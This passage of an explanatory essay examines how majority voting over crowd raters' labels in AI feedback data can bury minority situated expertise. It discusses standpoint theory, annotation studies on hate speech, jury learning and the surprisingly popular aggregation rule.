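# Finding situated expertise in a crowd without naming the experts in advance

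## What situated expertise is and how a vote can hide it

Situated expertise is knowledge a person has from their position or lived experience, whether or not they hold a credential. For example, a night nurse knows which alarms staff on the ward have learned to ignore, and someone who grew up with a dialect knows which of its words hurt. This knowledge matters in artificial intelligence because developers train and test language models, the systems behind chatbots, partly on judgments they collect from many people.

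Raters are people who label, score or compare items for a dataset, and their answers are called feedback data. When raters disagree, developers usually merge their answers. The simplest method is majority vote, which gives each item the answer most raters chose. If only a few raters have the relevant experience, the others outvote them. Developers can sometimes avoid this by finding the knowledgeable people beforehand and asking only them. If nobody has identified those people in advance, it is harder to recover their judgments, because developers have only the whole crowd's answers to work from.

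### From many answers to one label

Much feedback data goes into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of adjusting a model towards outputs that people judge better. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps. Raters rank the model's possible outputs. Where several raters judged the same output, developers merge their judgments. They use the results to build a reward model, a second model that scores any output. Finally, they fine-tune the language model to produce higher-scoring outputs. Some related methods skip the reward model and train on the preferences directly, but developers must still decide what to do when raters disagree.

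Merging raters' scores can remove a minority view from a dataset. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an open dataset of more than 40,000 comparisons built by the chip company NVIDIA. Three to five raters scored each pair of responses from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The team kept the three scores that agreed most, averaged them and rounded the result. It dropped the item if those three scores lay more than two points apart. If five raters give −2, −2, −1, +2 and +3, the first three scores are kept and the item gets a −2, which doesn't show that two people thought the opposite. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement between raters (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement) and credit it partly to this filtering. The figure is a fair description of the finished dataset, but it is weak evidence that the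 outliers were wrong, because it depends on discarding their scores.

Outliers are not rare, either. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined a dataset in which four raters judged each pair of responses, and found real disagreement about which response was better in about 39% of the pairs.

Even less information reaches the language model. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) describes the standard practice as fitting the reward model to the pooled judgments and then optimising a single score. Coyne points out that developers can train on the share of votes instead of the winning answer, so that "30% said yes" replaces "no". This preserves the disagreement, but when a question has a right answer, a model trained on a 30% share still learns that the answer is probably no.

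### Knowledge with a location

The idea of situated knowledge comes from feminist philosophy of science. In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) attacked the "god trick", the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere. Haraway argued that every view comes from a particular position, and that knowledge becomes more objective when people acknowledge theirs. Haraway rejected relativism just as firmly, because treating all positions as equal is another way of claiming to see from nowhere.

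Sandra Harding, Nancy Hartsock, Dorothy Smith, Patricia Hill Collins and others developed standpoint theory, which makes a bolder claim. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory*, the positions of people who lack social and economic privilege can become sites of epistemic privilege, meaning an advantage in what those people can know.

Wylie (2003), in *Why Standpoint Matters*, illustrates how that might work with Blanche, a fictional housecleaner and the heroine of a murder mystery by Barbara Neely. Blanche works for a rich white family in North Carolina whose members talk in front of her as though she were not there. She overhears their conversations, cleans up their messes and empties their rubbish, and she checks what she notices against the knowledge of the local Black community. Her living depends on reading her employers correctly, so she has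 become very good at it, and she works out the murder before the authorities do. But a person can have situated expertise on one matter and lack it on another. Wylie notes that factory workers may know intimately how managers squeeze more work out of them and still lack the background to understand why international capital brought the factory to their district.

Standpoint theorists therefore deny that marginalised people automatically know more. Tilton (2024) argues in *That's Above My Paygrade* that an automatic advantage in knowledge cannot explain why some marginalised people sincerely accept the ideologies that oppress them.

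*The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) applies this point to data collection. The paper distinguishes membership of a demographic group from a standpoint, which it describes as a set of concepts, habits of attention and skills of recognition that people achieve by reflecting with members of the group on the oppression it faces, and by resisting that oppression. Members are more likely than outsiders to achieve a standpoint, but some never do, and some outsiders do. In the paper's example of hate speech, a majority vote can discount the raters best placed to recognise harm. Recruiting more people from the same demographic group will not fix this if the recruits have had no chance to develop the relevant expertise, and the developers will wrongly believe that they have included it.

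Situated expertise is broader than a standpoint because it doesn't always require political reflection. People can learn what a word means in a particular neighbourhood through exposure alone, but they may need a good deal of political reflection to recognise a compliment as part of a demeaning pattern.

### A phrase that 30 raters in 100 understand

Suppose 100 raters judge whether a message demeans the group it addresses. The message looks harmless to most readers, but it contains a phrase that is an insult within one community. The 30 raters who know this usage answer yes, and the other 70 answer no. The majority vote is therefore no, although the ground truth (the correct answer to an item, where one exists and can be checked) is yes.

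The 70 read the message competently and gave the answer their information supported. The 30 are not necessarily the members of the community, since some members may have grown up elsewhere and never heard the phrase, while a teacher who works there may know it well.

The vote fails because the 70 share one wrong reading, so they all give the same wrong answer. If they had realised that they did not know and tossed coins, about 35 of them would have answered yes, and yes would have won by about 65 to 35.

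### Why a larger crowd makes it worse

The usual case for voting on factual questions rests on a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published in 1785. A question has two possible answers, one of them correct. Each of *n* voters (an odd number, to avoid ties) picks the correct answer with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The majority is correct when more than half of the voters are, which happens with probability

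P(majority correct) = Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. If *p* exceeds one half, this probability rises with the number of voters and approaches certainty. The reason is the law of large numbers: as the crowd grows, the share of correct votes settles at *p*, and *p* is more than half.

The same law works in reverse when *p* is below one half. For example, *p* is 0.3 when raters are drawn at random from a large population in which 30% know the phrase.

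| Number of raters | Chance of a correct majority if p = 0.6 | Chance of a correct majority if p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 30% |
| 3 | 65% | 22% |
| 11 | 75% | 8% |
| 101 | 98% | about 0.001% |

On this item, a single rater picked at random is more likely to be right than the vote of any larger panel. Allowing raters to differ in ability does not make the vote reliable either. Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *OpinionRank*, cite a generalised theorem that requires only an average accuracy above one half, but this item does not meet that condition, because 30 raters who are right and 70 who are wrong have an average accuracy of 0.3.

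Dietrich and Spiekermann, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), point out that people may be right more often than not across all questions and still be mostly wrong on a particular kind, such as questions where the evidence misleads. Voters also share a language, concepts and evidence, which correlates their mistakes even when they never speak to one another. In the more realistic theorem that Dietrich and Spiekermann defend, the accuracy of a growing majority is capped at the probability that the circumstances point voters towards the truth, plus half the probability that they point neither way. If 95 messages in 100 were plain to everyone and the other 5 depended on one community's usage, which most raters did not know, an enormous crowd would score 95%. That score looks excellent, so a developer could easily fail to notice that the crowd got practically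 all of those 5 wrong.

Adding 41 raters who know the phrase would swing the vote, 71 to 70. But to recruit them, someone must already know which phrase is at issue and who understands it.

### Knowledge, values and carelessness

The same 30-to-70 split can arise when the 30 have no special knowledge. All 100 raters might understand the phrase but disagree about values, with 30 holding that an insult between friends still demeans and 70 holding that it does not. Or the message might be harmless, with 40 careful raters answering no and 60 clicking at random, so that about 30 answer yes and 70 answer no. A developer should side with the 30 when they have the knowledge, side with the 70 when carelessness produced the split, and keep both views in some form when the dispute is about values. A rule that uses only the count for this one message cannot distinguish these cases.

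Developers often treat every dissenting rater as careless. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, blame this partly on the word "bias". In statistics, a rater whose answers lie far from the group's average counts as biased if one takes that average as the truth, but that doesn't mean the rater is prejudiced. When the outlier belongs to the affected community and understands the context better, the average may instead reflect the other raters' prejudice.

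*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulates an unusually pure case of differing values. It assigned 60 artificial raters to three equal groups, one preferring answers of 20 to 35 words, another preferring 60 to 90 words, and a third preferring technical, formal answers of middling length. The groups contradict one another, but nobody is mistaken, so there is no correct answer for any aggregation rule to find. Under Coyne's distinction between evidence and authority, raters who supply evidence about a fact count because of what they know, while raters who exercise authority count because of whom they represent. Raters with authority can settle a dispute without anyone having been right.

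Many real items mix the two. Whether a message demeans someone depends on what its words mean in that community, which is a matter of fact, and on what counts as demeaning, which is partly a matter of values. The 30/70 example assumes that everyone who understands the phrase agrees on what counts as demeaning. In other cases, as Fleisig and colleagues note, reasonable people who fully understand a task may still disagree, and then there may be no ground truth. Fazelpour and Fleisher warn against the opposite mistake of respecting disagreement only on "subjective" tasks. They describe an evaluator who spots a privacy risk in a model's output because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with it. A vote would still count her as an outlier, even though her question has a right answer.

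Carelessness is the easiest of these to detect, given enough items. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) uses a rater's inconsistency to test whether their answers express real preferences. Someone who knows the phrase should give the same answer when it is repeated, while someone clicking at random often will not. But consistency does not prove knowledge, because the 70 would be consistent too.

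### What is left when nobody names the experts

Developers who want expert judgments usually pick the experts first. For NVIDIA's dataset, raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers. This is sensible when formal qualifications show who has the knowledge, but no qualification shows who knows the insults used in a particular neighbourhood.

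People asked to declare their own expertise can misjudge it. Coyne reports that when OpenAI recruited raters for InstructGPT, it asked applicants to assess how well they could identify sensitive speech aimed at different groups. The 70 in the example could answer such a question honestly and still be wrong, because they do not know they are missing anything. OpenAI also set a soft threshold of 75% agreement with its own researchers. If the researchers had never heard the phrase either, such a test would count against the people who had heard it.

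Demographic quotas select raters by group membership, which doesn't guarantee that they have the relevant knowledge. Quotas also require the developer to guess which characteristics matter. Fleisig and colleagues cite work on hate speech in which race helped predict disagreement but gender and education did not. In the same work, a rater's use of social media was also a useful predictor.

The relevant expertise changes from item to item. Wylie argues that which standpoints make a difference "cannot be settled in the abstract, in advance". A developer who knows where the expertise lies should use that knowledge, and Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend partnering with community leaders and advocacy groups to do so. But nobody can list every community whose usage will matter across 40,000 varied items.

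A method that doesn't rely on credentials, quotas or self-declared expertise can still use the answers themselves. It can also ask raters for meta-predictions, which are estimates of how other raters will answer, and build up a record of each rater's answers. The 30 may well expect to be outnumbered, since they know that the phrase is obscure, while the 70 have little reason to expect many people to answer yes. The surprisingly popular rule uses this difference by choosing the answer whose share of the vote is higher than the raters predicted on average. To use a rater's record, developers can compare earlier answers with those of other raters, or with the known answers to gold questions, which they insert as a test. A reputation weight is the influence a rater gets based on that record.

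Fazelpour and Fleisher doubt that any refinement of this sort can be enough. They argue that disagreement is productive when people interact and give reasons, which a rater working alone cannot do. The example supports them to some extent, since any one of the 30 could probably settle the matter in a sentence by explaining what the phrase means. Without that explanation, a rule that receives only answers, predictions and records has to infer from the numbers that some raters know something the others do not.

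## What is lost when raters' answers are merged

The 30 raters who knew the phrase were hypothetical, so it was easy to say they were right. Real datasets rarely show which raters are right. Some do keep each rater's label, and researchers have used those labels to study where people disagree and what a model learns when it is trained only on the winning answer.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines HateXplain, a public collection of 20,148 posts. Three crowd workers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. They disagreed on 48.7% of the posts in the training portion. In the test portion they disagreed on 950 posts, and on 405 of those (42.6%) nobody chose normal, so they disagreed only about whether the post was hate speech or offensive.

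Muhumuza and colleagues think that raters draw this line in different places. The raters had also highlighted the words behind their choices, so the team could test another explanation, that somebody had misread the post. The team took pairs of raters who had given one of these boundary posts different labels, and divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number that at least one had highlighted. The result was at least one half for 58.2% of the pairs, and some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. Many of these raters seem to have read the post the same way but judged it differently.

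However, the concentration of disputes at this boundary is less striking than it sounds. In the other 57% of disputed posts, at least one rater chose "normal". "Offensive" is also the middle of the three labels, so it would probably be involved in the most disputes even if raters disagreed only because they occasionally picked an adjacent label by mistake.

The team then trained three classifiers, all built on BERT, a small and fairly old language model. One learned from majority labels and another from vote shares. The third had a separate output for each of the 106 raters who had labelled at least 50 training posts, and averaged those outputs to classify a new post.

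| | Majority labels | Vote shares | One output per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where raters agreed | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy where raters disagreed | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy on disputed "offensive" posts | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong on a boundary post | 71% | 65% | 50% |

Confidence here is the probability a classifier gives to the label it picks. A platform that sends only low-confidence posts to human moderators would miss many of the first classifier's boundary errors. The third classifier has lower confidence, partly because averaging outputs that favour different labels lowers the highest probability.

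"Wrong" here means different from the majority label, the only reference label HateXplain has, so a classifier that agreed with a lone rater who knew better would be counted as wrong. The experiment shows that a model trained on majority labels can be confident about posts that divided the raters, but it can't show that the dissenters were right. Muhumuza and colleagues concede that with three raters per post and no information about who the raters were, they cannot tell a cultural difference from a personal quirk or a mistake.

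### Who gets asked

Some disagreement among raters is lost before their answers are merged. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on data annotation (labelling) from 2020 to 2025. The review started with 30,897 papers from seven conferences on machine learning, language technology, human-computer interaction and the ethics of computing. A keyword filter cut these to 3,043, screening titles and abstracts cut them to 489, and reading the full papers left 346.

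They say developers tend to treat raters as interchangeable and to pick them for past accuracy, speed and low disagreement with other raters. The last criterion has the same weakness as OpenAI's agreement threshold, because a platform that relied on it could stop giving work to the people who know what most raters don't. Projects that do look for expertise usually look for professional certificates or broad demographic labels, and ignore what people know from, for example, living with a disability. Workers who fear that a client will refuse to pay also suppress their own reading and guess what the client wants.

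The review also finds that 252 of the 346 studies (73%) focused on the Global North and 35 on the Global South. Data cleaning can also remove small groups. Munir and colleagues cite work by Simson, Fabris and Kern in which 42% of experiments excluded minorities by discarding categories with few people. Majority vote is still the standard way to settle any remaining disagreement, and the usual measures of agreement reward developers for discarding outliers, as in NVIDIA's dataset.

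The review covers what researchers publish, which may differ from what AI companies do. Only 29 of the 346 papers (8%) were mainly about AI alignment or RLHF. The search terms included "positionality" and "epistemic justice", which critics of standard practice favour. The team also grouped papers by theme without counting how many datasets relied on a majority vote. The review is therefore good evidence that the problem occurs in many kinds of work, but it gives little indication of how often.

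### Community members and outsiders

Waseem (2016) compared feminist and anti-racist activists with crowd workers as raters of hate speech from Twitter and found that the two groups disagreed systematically, according to *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021). *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) reports that the less experienced raters were more likely to call something hate speech, so experience can also help a rater recognize that a post is harmless.

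In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (2019), Patton, Blandfort and colleagues had four people label 1,851 tweets with images, posted by 173 users in the online network of a young gang member in Chicago. Two were local experts, a community member and an outreach worker, chosen by a violence-prevention organisation. The other two were social work students who had learned about the area's history and gang rivalries, spent a week observing users' accounts and practised on 100 posts. All four marked whether each tweet showed aggression, loss or substance use.

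The two students saw aggression in 2.9% and 4.8% of the tweets, while the two local experts saw it in 13.4% and 20.3%. The two pairs disagreed about aggression on 19.0% of tweets, and in about 95% of those cases only the locals saw it. They mostly agreed on loss and substance use. So local experience made a large difference to one of the three labels, despite the students' training.

Hand gestures account for much of the gap. They appeared in 572 tweets, and the pairs disagreed on about 42% of them. The local experts could distinguish "throwing up" a gang's sign, which shows allegiance, from "throwing down", which shows disrespect. The two students didn't disagree with each other significantly more when a tweet included a gesture, because gestures didn't make either of them noticeably more likely to see aggression. Patton and colleagues conclude that adding more non-experts would probably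 not have revealed the problem. A third student who misread gestures in the same way would have given the students a three-to-two majority on many of the disputed tweets.

Four people are a small sample, and the local experts disagreed with each other about aggression on 13.4% of tweets, more than twice the students' rate of 5.7%. A developer who had hired only one of the experts would have got a rather different dataset.

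People like these are scarce on general crowdwork platforms, so Davani and colleagues expect majority votes to go against them. Prabhakaran, Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, studied how majority voting affected eight tasks in three datasets. Fleisig and colleagues cite that work as finding that merged labels are closer to white raters' opinions than to Black raters', because typical pools contain too few Black raters.

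### Predicting what the targeted group would say

If the raters whose answers should count are too few to win a vote, a developer can name them and give their answers priority. But most items will have few or no labels from those raters, so two methods predict how they would have answered. Both use a dataset from Kumar and colleagues (2021) in which 17,280 raters scored 107,620 online comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), with five raters per comment. The raters also gave personal details such as race, gender and politics.

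Fleisig and colleagues use two models. One identifies the group a comment might harm. The other predicts a rater's score from the comment, a description of the rater in ordinary words, and the rater's answers to a survey about online life. For a new comment, the system identifies the target group, finds raters who belong to it, and predicts their scores. If the predicted scores differ from the majority's, the developer can treat the label as suspect or pass the comment to a human moderator.

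They measured mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and actual scores. The error was 0.59 points when predicting the average score given by members of the targeted group, compared with 0.76 for a model that ignored who the raters were. Identifying the targeted groups was the weakest step. The team checked 100 comments by hand and found the list of targeted groups exactly right in 58% and at least partly right in 81%. Comments where the model missed a group most often targeted people by race.

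### Letting the developer pick a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets the developer describe who should sit in each of twelve jury seats. The developer might ask for six women and six men, or specify a seat more narrowly, such as a Black woman who is politically conservative. The system finds raters who fit, predicts each one's score for a new comment and averages the twelve scores. It repeats this with 100 randomly drawn juries of the same composition and takes the median of their averages. An average of 1 or more means "toxic".

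Suppose the model predicts a toxicity score of 1.4 from women and 0.8 from men. A jury of six women and six men averages 1.1, so the comment is labeled toxic. With three women and nine men, the average is 0.95, and it isn't. The system can search for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision, which shows the developer how much the decision depends on the jury's makeup. Developers can also vary the jury by topic, such as by adding women for comments that mention #MeToo.

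Gordon and colleagues asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries, and analysed 16 of the juries. The share of non-white members on these juries was 2.9 times that among the dataset's raters, and the juries reversed an average of 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions. Reversals were more common for comments on which the original raters had disagreed. So the choice of jury affects decisions in practice, but nobody had an independent way to check whether the reversed decisions were better.

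Because the two teams used the same dataset, their errors in predicting individual raters' scores can sit side by side.

| What the model has about the rater | Fleisig and colleagues | Gordon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, only the comment | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Demographic details | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Demographic details and survey answers | 0.69 | – |
| Demographic details and an individual identifier | 0.85 | 0.61 |

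An identifier links all of one person's scores, so the model can learn that person's habits. In jury learning, adding demographic details reduced the error by 0.09, and adding the identifier reduced it by a further 0.20. Identifiers helped Fleisig and colleagues' model little, probably because it is a language model and handles descriptions in words better than arbitrary codes.

Later work supports this. Orlikowski and colleagues found in 2025 that a rater's earlier judgments predicted new ones far better than demographics did (cited in Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026, *Activating the Annotator*).

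### The case for and against choosing by identity

Fleisig and colleagues argue for listening to the targeted group because its members bear the harm and are likely to have the most relevant experience. Gordon and colleagues add that every classifier already favors some people's judgments over others'. The implicit jury in their dataset was 74% white, though no developer had chosen that figure as a policy. People can at least inspect and dispute an explicit jury. These arguments are good when the developer knows what a comment is about and whom it concerns.

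Developers often don't know which group a text refers to, and an outsider may not notice that a coded phrase refers to anyone at all. Fleisig and colleagues object to human-picked juries for this reason, so they automate the choice of group. But their model names exactly the right groups 58% of the time, so much of the problem remains.

The data is also sensitive. To assemble a jury on homophobic abuse, a developer needs raters' sexual orientation on file, and an attacker might identify the raters by linking that file to other records. In a country that persecutes a group, its members may be unable to disclose their membership safely. Fleisig and colleagues matched the accuracy of the full demographic questionnaire with only three facts about a rater: race, types of social media used, and whether the rater thinks toxic posts are a problem. This reduces the amount of personal data collected,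 but race is still sensitive.

Asking members of targeted communities to label the content aimed at them would also put a lot of work on a small group. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend this approach, but warn that repeated exposure to slurs and threats does psychological harm. They want fair pay, content warnings, voluntary participation and mental-health support.

Another objection is that identity categories treat a group as uniform. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed language, criticises comparisons of white and non-white raters for assuming that all people of colour experience hate in similar ways. Both prediction methods reduce this problem by modelling individual raters, and Fleisig and colleagues also predict how much the group's members will disagree. But a jury still has to return one verdict, which can again override the views of a minority within the minority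 group.

Choosing raters by identity may not even select for the experience a developer wants, because belonging to a group does not by itself give someone a standpoint. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed tested this with 104 raters and 30 ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender. They chose posts that people with experience of the subject would plausibly read differently, and recruited 52 of the raters for direct experience, such as having migrated or belonging to a minority religion. Those raters felt that the posts were more relevant to them, but their harm ratings did not differ detectably from the others' (p = 0.61).

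A sample of this size could easily miss a modest difference, and the posts were synthetic, so the result doesn't prove that experience is irrelevant. The other half of the experiment suggests one explanation. Before labelling, 60 of the raters talked briefly with an AI model about how the topic related to their own lives, then read a summary of what they had said. These raters gave an average harm rating of 3.12 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.78 for raters who did not have the conversation, and they agreed with each other less. The effect was larger among people the team had not recruited for experience, who often drew on a part of their lives that the screening had not asked about.

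The conversation may have led people to think the researchers wanted them to find harm. Munir and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that such a hint should have pushed everyone the same way, and the answers instead became more spread out. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because people respond to hints to different degrees.

### Better informed, or only different?

Nearly all of this research shows that people with different experience answer differently, but much less of it shows that one side was right, which anyone looking for situated expertise needs to know.

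Patton and colleagues come closest. In interviews, one local expert recognised a handmade card as the kind people make in prison and send out, and so labelled the photo as loss. Both experts identified a set of drawn faces as well-known local rappers who had been killed. A researcher could check both identifications.

Whether a tweet is aggressive is harder to check, and the local experts may have had a reason besides knowledge for seeing more aggression. Patton and colleagues suggest that they may lean towards that label for safety, because missing a threat could get someone they know killed, while the students may use it less to avoid reinforcing a stereotype. Either motive would shift the labels even if both groups knew the same things. The evidence from gestures supports a gap in knowledge, but it doesn't show how much of the 19% comes from that gap.

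The prediction methods cannot show whether a group's answers reflect expertise, because their error figures measure how well a model guesses what people answered. If a group were mistaken, a perfect model would reproduce the mistake. The details about raters that help prediction are not obviously knowledge, either. In the tests by Fleisig and colleagues, the most useful single fact about a rater was whether they thought toxic posts were a problem, which sounds more like an attitude. Race came next, but adding only race to the comment left the error at 0.88, no better than using the comment alone.

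Few studies have a firmer test. The review by Munir, Mah and colleagues cites work by Wallace and colleagues in which people with direct experience of a subject labelled more accurately than paid crowd workers. But the people with experience were also volunteers, and the review elsewhere attributes volunteers' accuracy to their motivation, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their knowledge. The review also cites a cleaner case from Säuberli and colleagues, who studied simplified texts for people with intellectual disabilities. Professional experts often overestimated how much these readers would understand, as tests of the readers showed.

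## Choosing the answer that is more popular than people expected

Developers can rarely check whether dissenting raters know something the others don't, so they need a way to tell from the crowd's reports. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) offers one, the surprisingly popular rule, which needs only one extra question per item.

For a yes-or-no item, it works like this:

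1. Each rater answers yes or no.
2. Each rater makes a meta-prediction of the percentage who will answer yes.
3. The developer averages all the estimates, from yes-sayers and no-sayers together.
4. If the actual share of yes answers is above that average, the result is yes. If it is below, the result is no.

In the earlier example, 30 of 100 raters recognise a phrase in the message as an insult. Suppose those 30 know that the phrase is obscure and predict, on average, that 20% of raters will answer "yes". The other 70 see nothing wrong with the message and predict 8%. The mean prediction is 0.30 × 20% + 0.70 × 8% = 11.6%. The actual share is 30%, which is higher than predicted, so "yes" wins even though 70 raters answered "no".

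The rule replaces the usual 50% threshold with one that depends on what people expect. If the people who give an answer predict a share *a* for it, and everyone else predicts a share *b*, the answer wins when its actual share is above b / (1 − a + b). In the example, this threshold is 0.08 / 0.88, or about 9%, so 10 knowledgeable raters in 100 would have been enough.

The developer doesn't need to know who the 30 are or how well they answered earlier items, and no one has to find out the right answer. Prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, also let a few informed people move the result, but they need a known outcome to settle the bets.

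### Two possible worlds

The best-known example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes because they know it is a large, historic city in that state. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg.

Prelec and colleagues ask the reader to imagine two worlds. In one, Philadelphia is the capital and 90% of people say yes. In the other, it isn't, and 60% say yes. Yes wins the vote in both worlds, so people can't tell from the winning answer which world is real. Suppose people know these two percentages but not which world they live in. Each person will predict a yes share between 60% and 90%, depending on which world they find more likely. In the real world, the yes share is 60%, which is below the average prediction, so the surprisingly popular answer is no.

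The 30/70 example fits the same model. Suppose all the raters start out believing that a message like this has an 18.5% chance of demeaning someone, and that 30% of raters would answer yes if it does and 4.3% if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a rater who recognises the phrase should then be 61% sure that the message demeans someone, and a rater who doesn't should be 14% sure. Their predictions of how many raters will answer yes then match those in the example: the first predicts 0.61 × 30% + 0.39 × 4.3%, or about 20%, and the second predicts 0.14 × 30% + 0.86 × 4.3%, or about 8%.

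### The theorem and what it assumes

Prelec and colleagues prove that when a question has two possible answers, people on average underestimate how many people vote for the correct one, unless everyone votes for it.

Let A be the share of people who vote for the correct answer in the actual world, and B the share who would vote for that same answer in a world where it was wrong. Let π be the probability that everyone gives this answer at the start, and c the probability that it is correct given that a randomly chosen person voted for it. Bayes' rule gives

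A / B = [c / (1 − c)] × [(1 − π) / π].

People vote for an answer only when their evidence makes it likely enough, so c is higher than π. The right-hand side is therefore above 1, and A is larger than B. This means an answer gets more votes when it is true than when it is false, even if it loses the vote in both cases.

The second step is to show that people, on average, underestimate the correct answer's share. Someone who gives the correct answer probability q predicts that its share will be qA + (1 − q)B. Since B is smaller than A, this prediction is below A unless q is 1. The average prediction is therefore also below A, which is the actual share in a very large crowd.

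The proof needs several assumptions:

- Everyone has a common prior, meaning that they start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have since observed. They also know how often people would observe each kind of evidence in each world.
- Given the truth, one person's evidence is independent of another's.
- The crowd is large enough for chance variation in the votes to vanish.
- People reason correctly and report honestly.

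The common prior is a demanding assumption for the 70 in the example. They have never heard the phrase, so they are unlikely to know how many people would recognise an insult that they themselves missed. The rule often works anyway. If the 70 had predicted 0% instead of 8%, yes would have won by a larger margin. Prelec and colleagues also show that the result still holds if people predict the vote in whichever world they find more likely. People who find the task too hard may predict an even split, which moves the result towards the majority's answer. If everyone predicts 50%, the rule is the same as majority vote.

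Answers can depend on a shared source without anyone noticing. If all 30 people had learned about the phrase from one viral post, their answers would together provide only one piece of evidence.

### Why confidence is not enough

Weighting answers by how sure raters say they are is simpler, but it would make things worse in the worked example, because the 70 are 86% sure of their answer and the 30 are only 61% sure of theirs.

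Prelec and colleagues prove that no method using only votes and confidence can always find the right answer. They construct idealised versions of two questions, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (it isn't) and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina (it is). The prior beliefs differ, but the votes and confidence levels are identical.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
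| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average predicted share of yes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

Anyone who saw only the first three rows would have to give the same answer to both questions, and so would get one wrong. The predictions distinguish the two cases. The general proof shows that, for any pattern of votes and confidence and any choice of answer, one can construct prior beliefs under which that answer is correct and ideal respondents produce exactly that pattern.

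So predictions contain information that confidence doesn't. But this result assumes ideal respondents, and real people's predictions may not be good enough to use.

### When beliefs about others are enough

Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2026) show in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs* that, in a large crowd, people's beliefs and their expectations of the average belief are together enough to identify the truth under fairly weak conditions. This holds for any finite number of possible answers. Their method estimates what the crowd would look like in each possible world, then picks the world that best matches the actual crowd.

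For a yes-or-no question, one version needs everyone's answer, plus the confidence and prediction of just two people who answered differently. Take one of the 30, who is 61% sure that the message demeans and predicts 20% yes, and one of the 70, who puts the chance at 14% and predicts 8%. Let A be the share of yes answers if the message demeans, and B the share if it doesn't. Then

0.61A + 0.39B = 20%

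0.14A + 0.86B = 8%.

Solving these gives A ≈ 30% and B ≈ 4%. The actual share is 30%, so the message demeans.

The method requires that different worlds produce different average beliefs, that people's beliefs vary enough for the equations to have a single solution, and that most people's evidence be nearly independent given the truth. Chen and colleagues warn that the last condition would fail in politics if everyone relied on the same few noisy news sources.

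The theory also allows people to be wrong about one another, which makes it more realistic. A version that averages over large groups still works if people's average errors about any two worlds add up to less than the gap between the average beliefs in those worlds. For example, if the average belief would be 40% in one world and 20% in the other, the two average errors must total less than 20 points. Individuals can make much larger errors as long as these mostly cancel out.

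The simple surprisingly popular rule can also fail when there are more than two options, because people may underestimate the popularity of several at once. Chen and colleagues give a three-option case in which the first is correct. Someone with one kind of evidence expects people to give the first option an average probability of 42.9% and the second 24.8%. The actual averages are 43.1% and 27.4%. Both are higher than expected, but the second exceeds its prediction by more, so the rule wrongly picks the second option.

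Prelec and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty and offered a different formula for multiple-choice questions. It multiplies each answer's share of the vote by a correction based on what supporters of each answer predict about the others. They prove that the formula works if the people who vote for an answer give it a higher probability than anyone else does. The three-option case doesn't meet that condition, and the formula fails there too. Many rating tasks have more than two options, such as the −3 to +3 scale in NVIDIA's dataset, so a developer would have to either accept this extra assumption or reduce the ratings to yes-or-no questions.

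### Small panels

The theorem concerns a very large crowd, but the datasets in the earlier sections had three to five raters per item. The worked example shows how much the number of raters matters. Suppose 18.5% of messages contain a phrase that 30% of raters recognise as an insult. The other messages are harmless, but 4.3% of raters answer yes to them. As before, raters who answer yes always predict that 20% of raters will say yes, and those who answer no always predict 8%.

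| Raters per message | Rule misses an insult | Rule flags a harmless message | All errors, surprisingly popular rule | All errors, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 34% | 12% | 16% | 15% |
| 25 | 1% | 9% | 8% | 18% |
| 101 | under 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 18% |

With three raters, a single yes is 33% of the answers, far above any plausible mean prediction of the yes share, so the rule always picks yes even if the other two raters say no. The rule catches most of the insults, but it also flags so many harmless messages that it makes slightly more errors than the vote. With 101 raters, it is nearly always right. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), a paper on combining answers from language models, also gives a small example in which the rule is right three times in four and the vote is right seven times in eight.

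A developer could save money by using large panels only for some items. But the items that most need a large panel are those where only a few people know something unusual, and a panel of three will often include none of them. In the example, all three raters miss the insult 34% of the time, and when they do, no rule for combining their answers can detect it.

### Tests on questions with known answers

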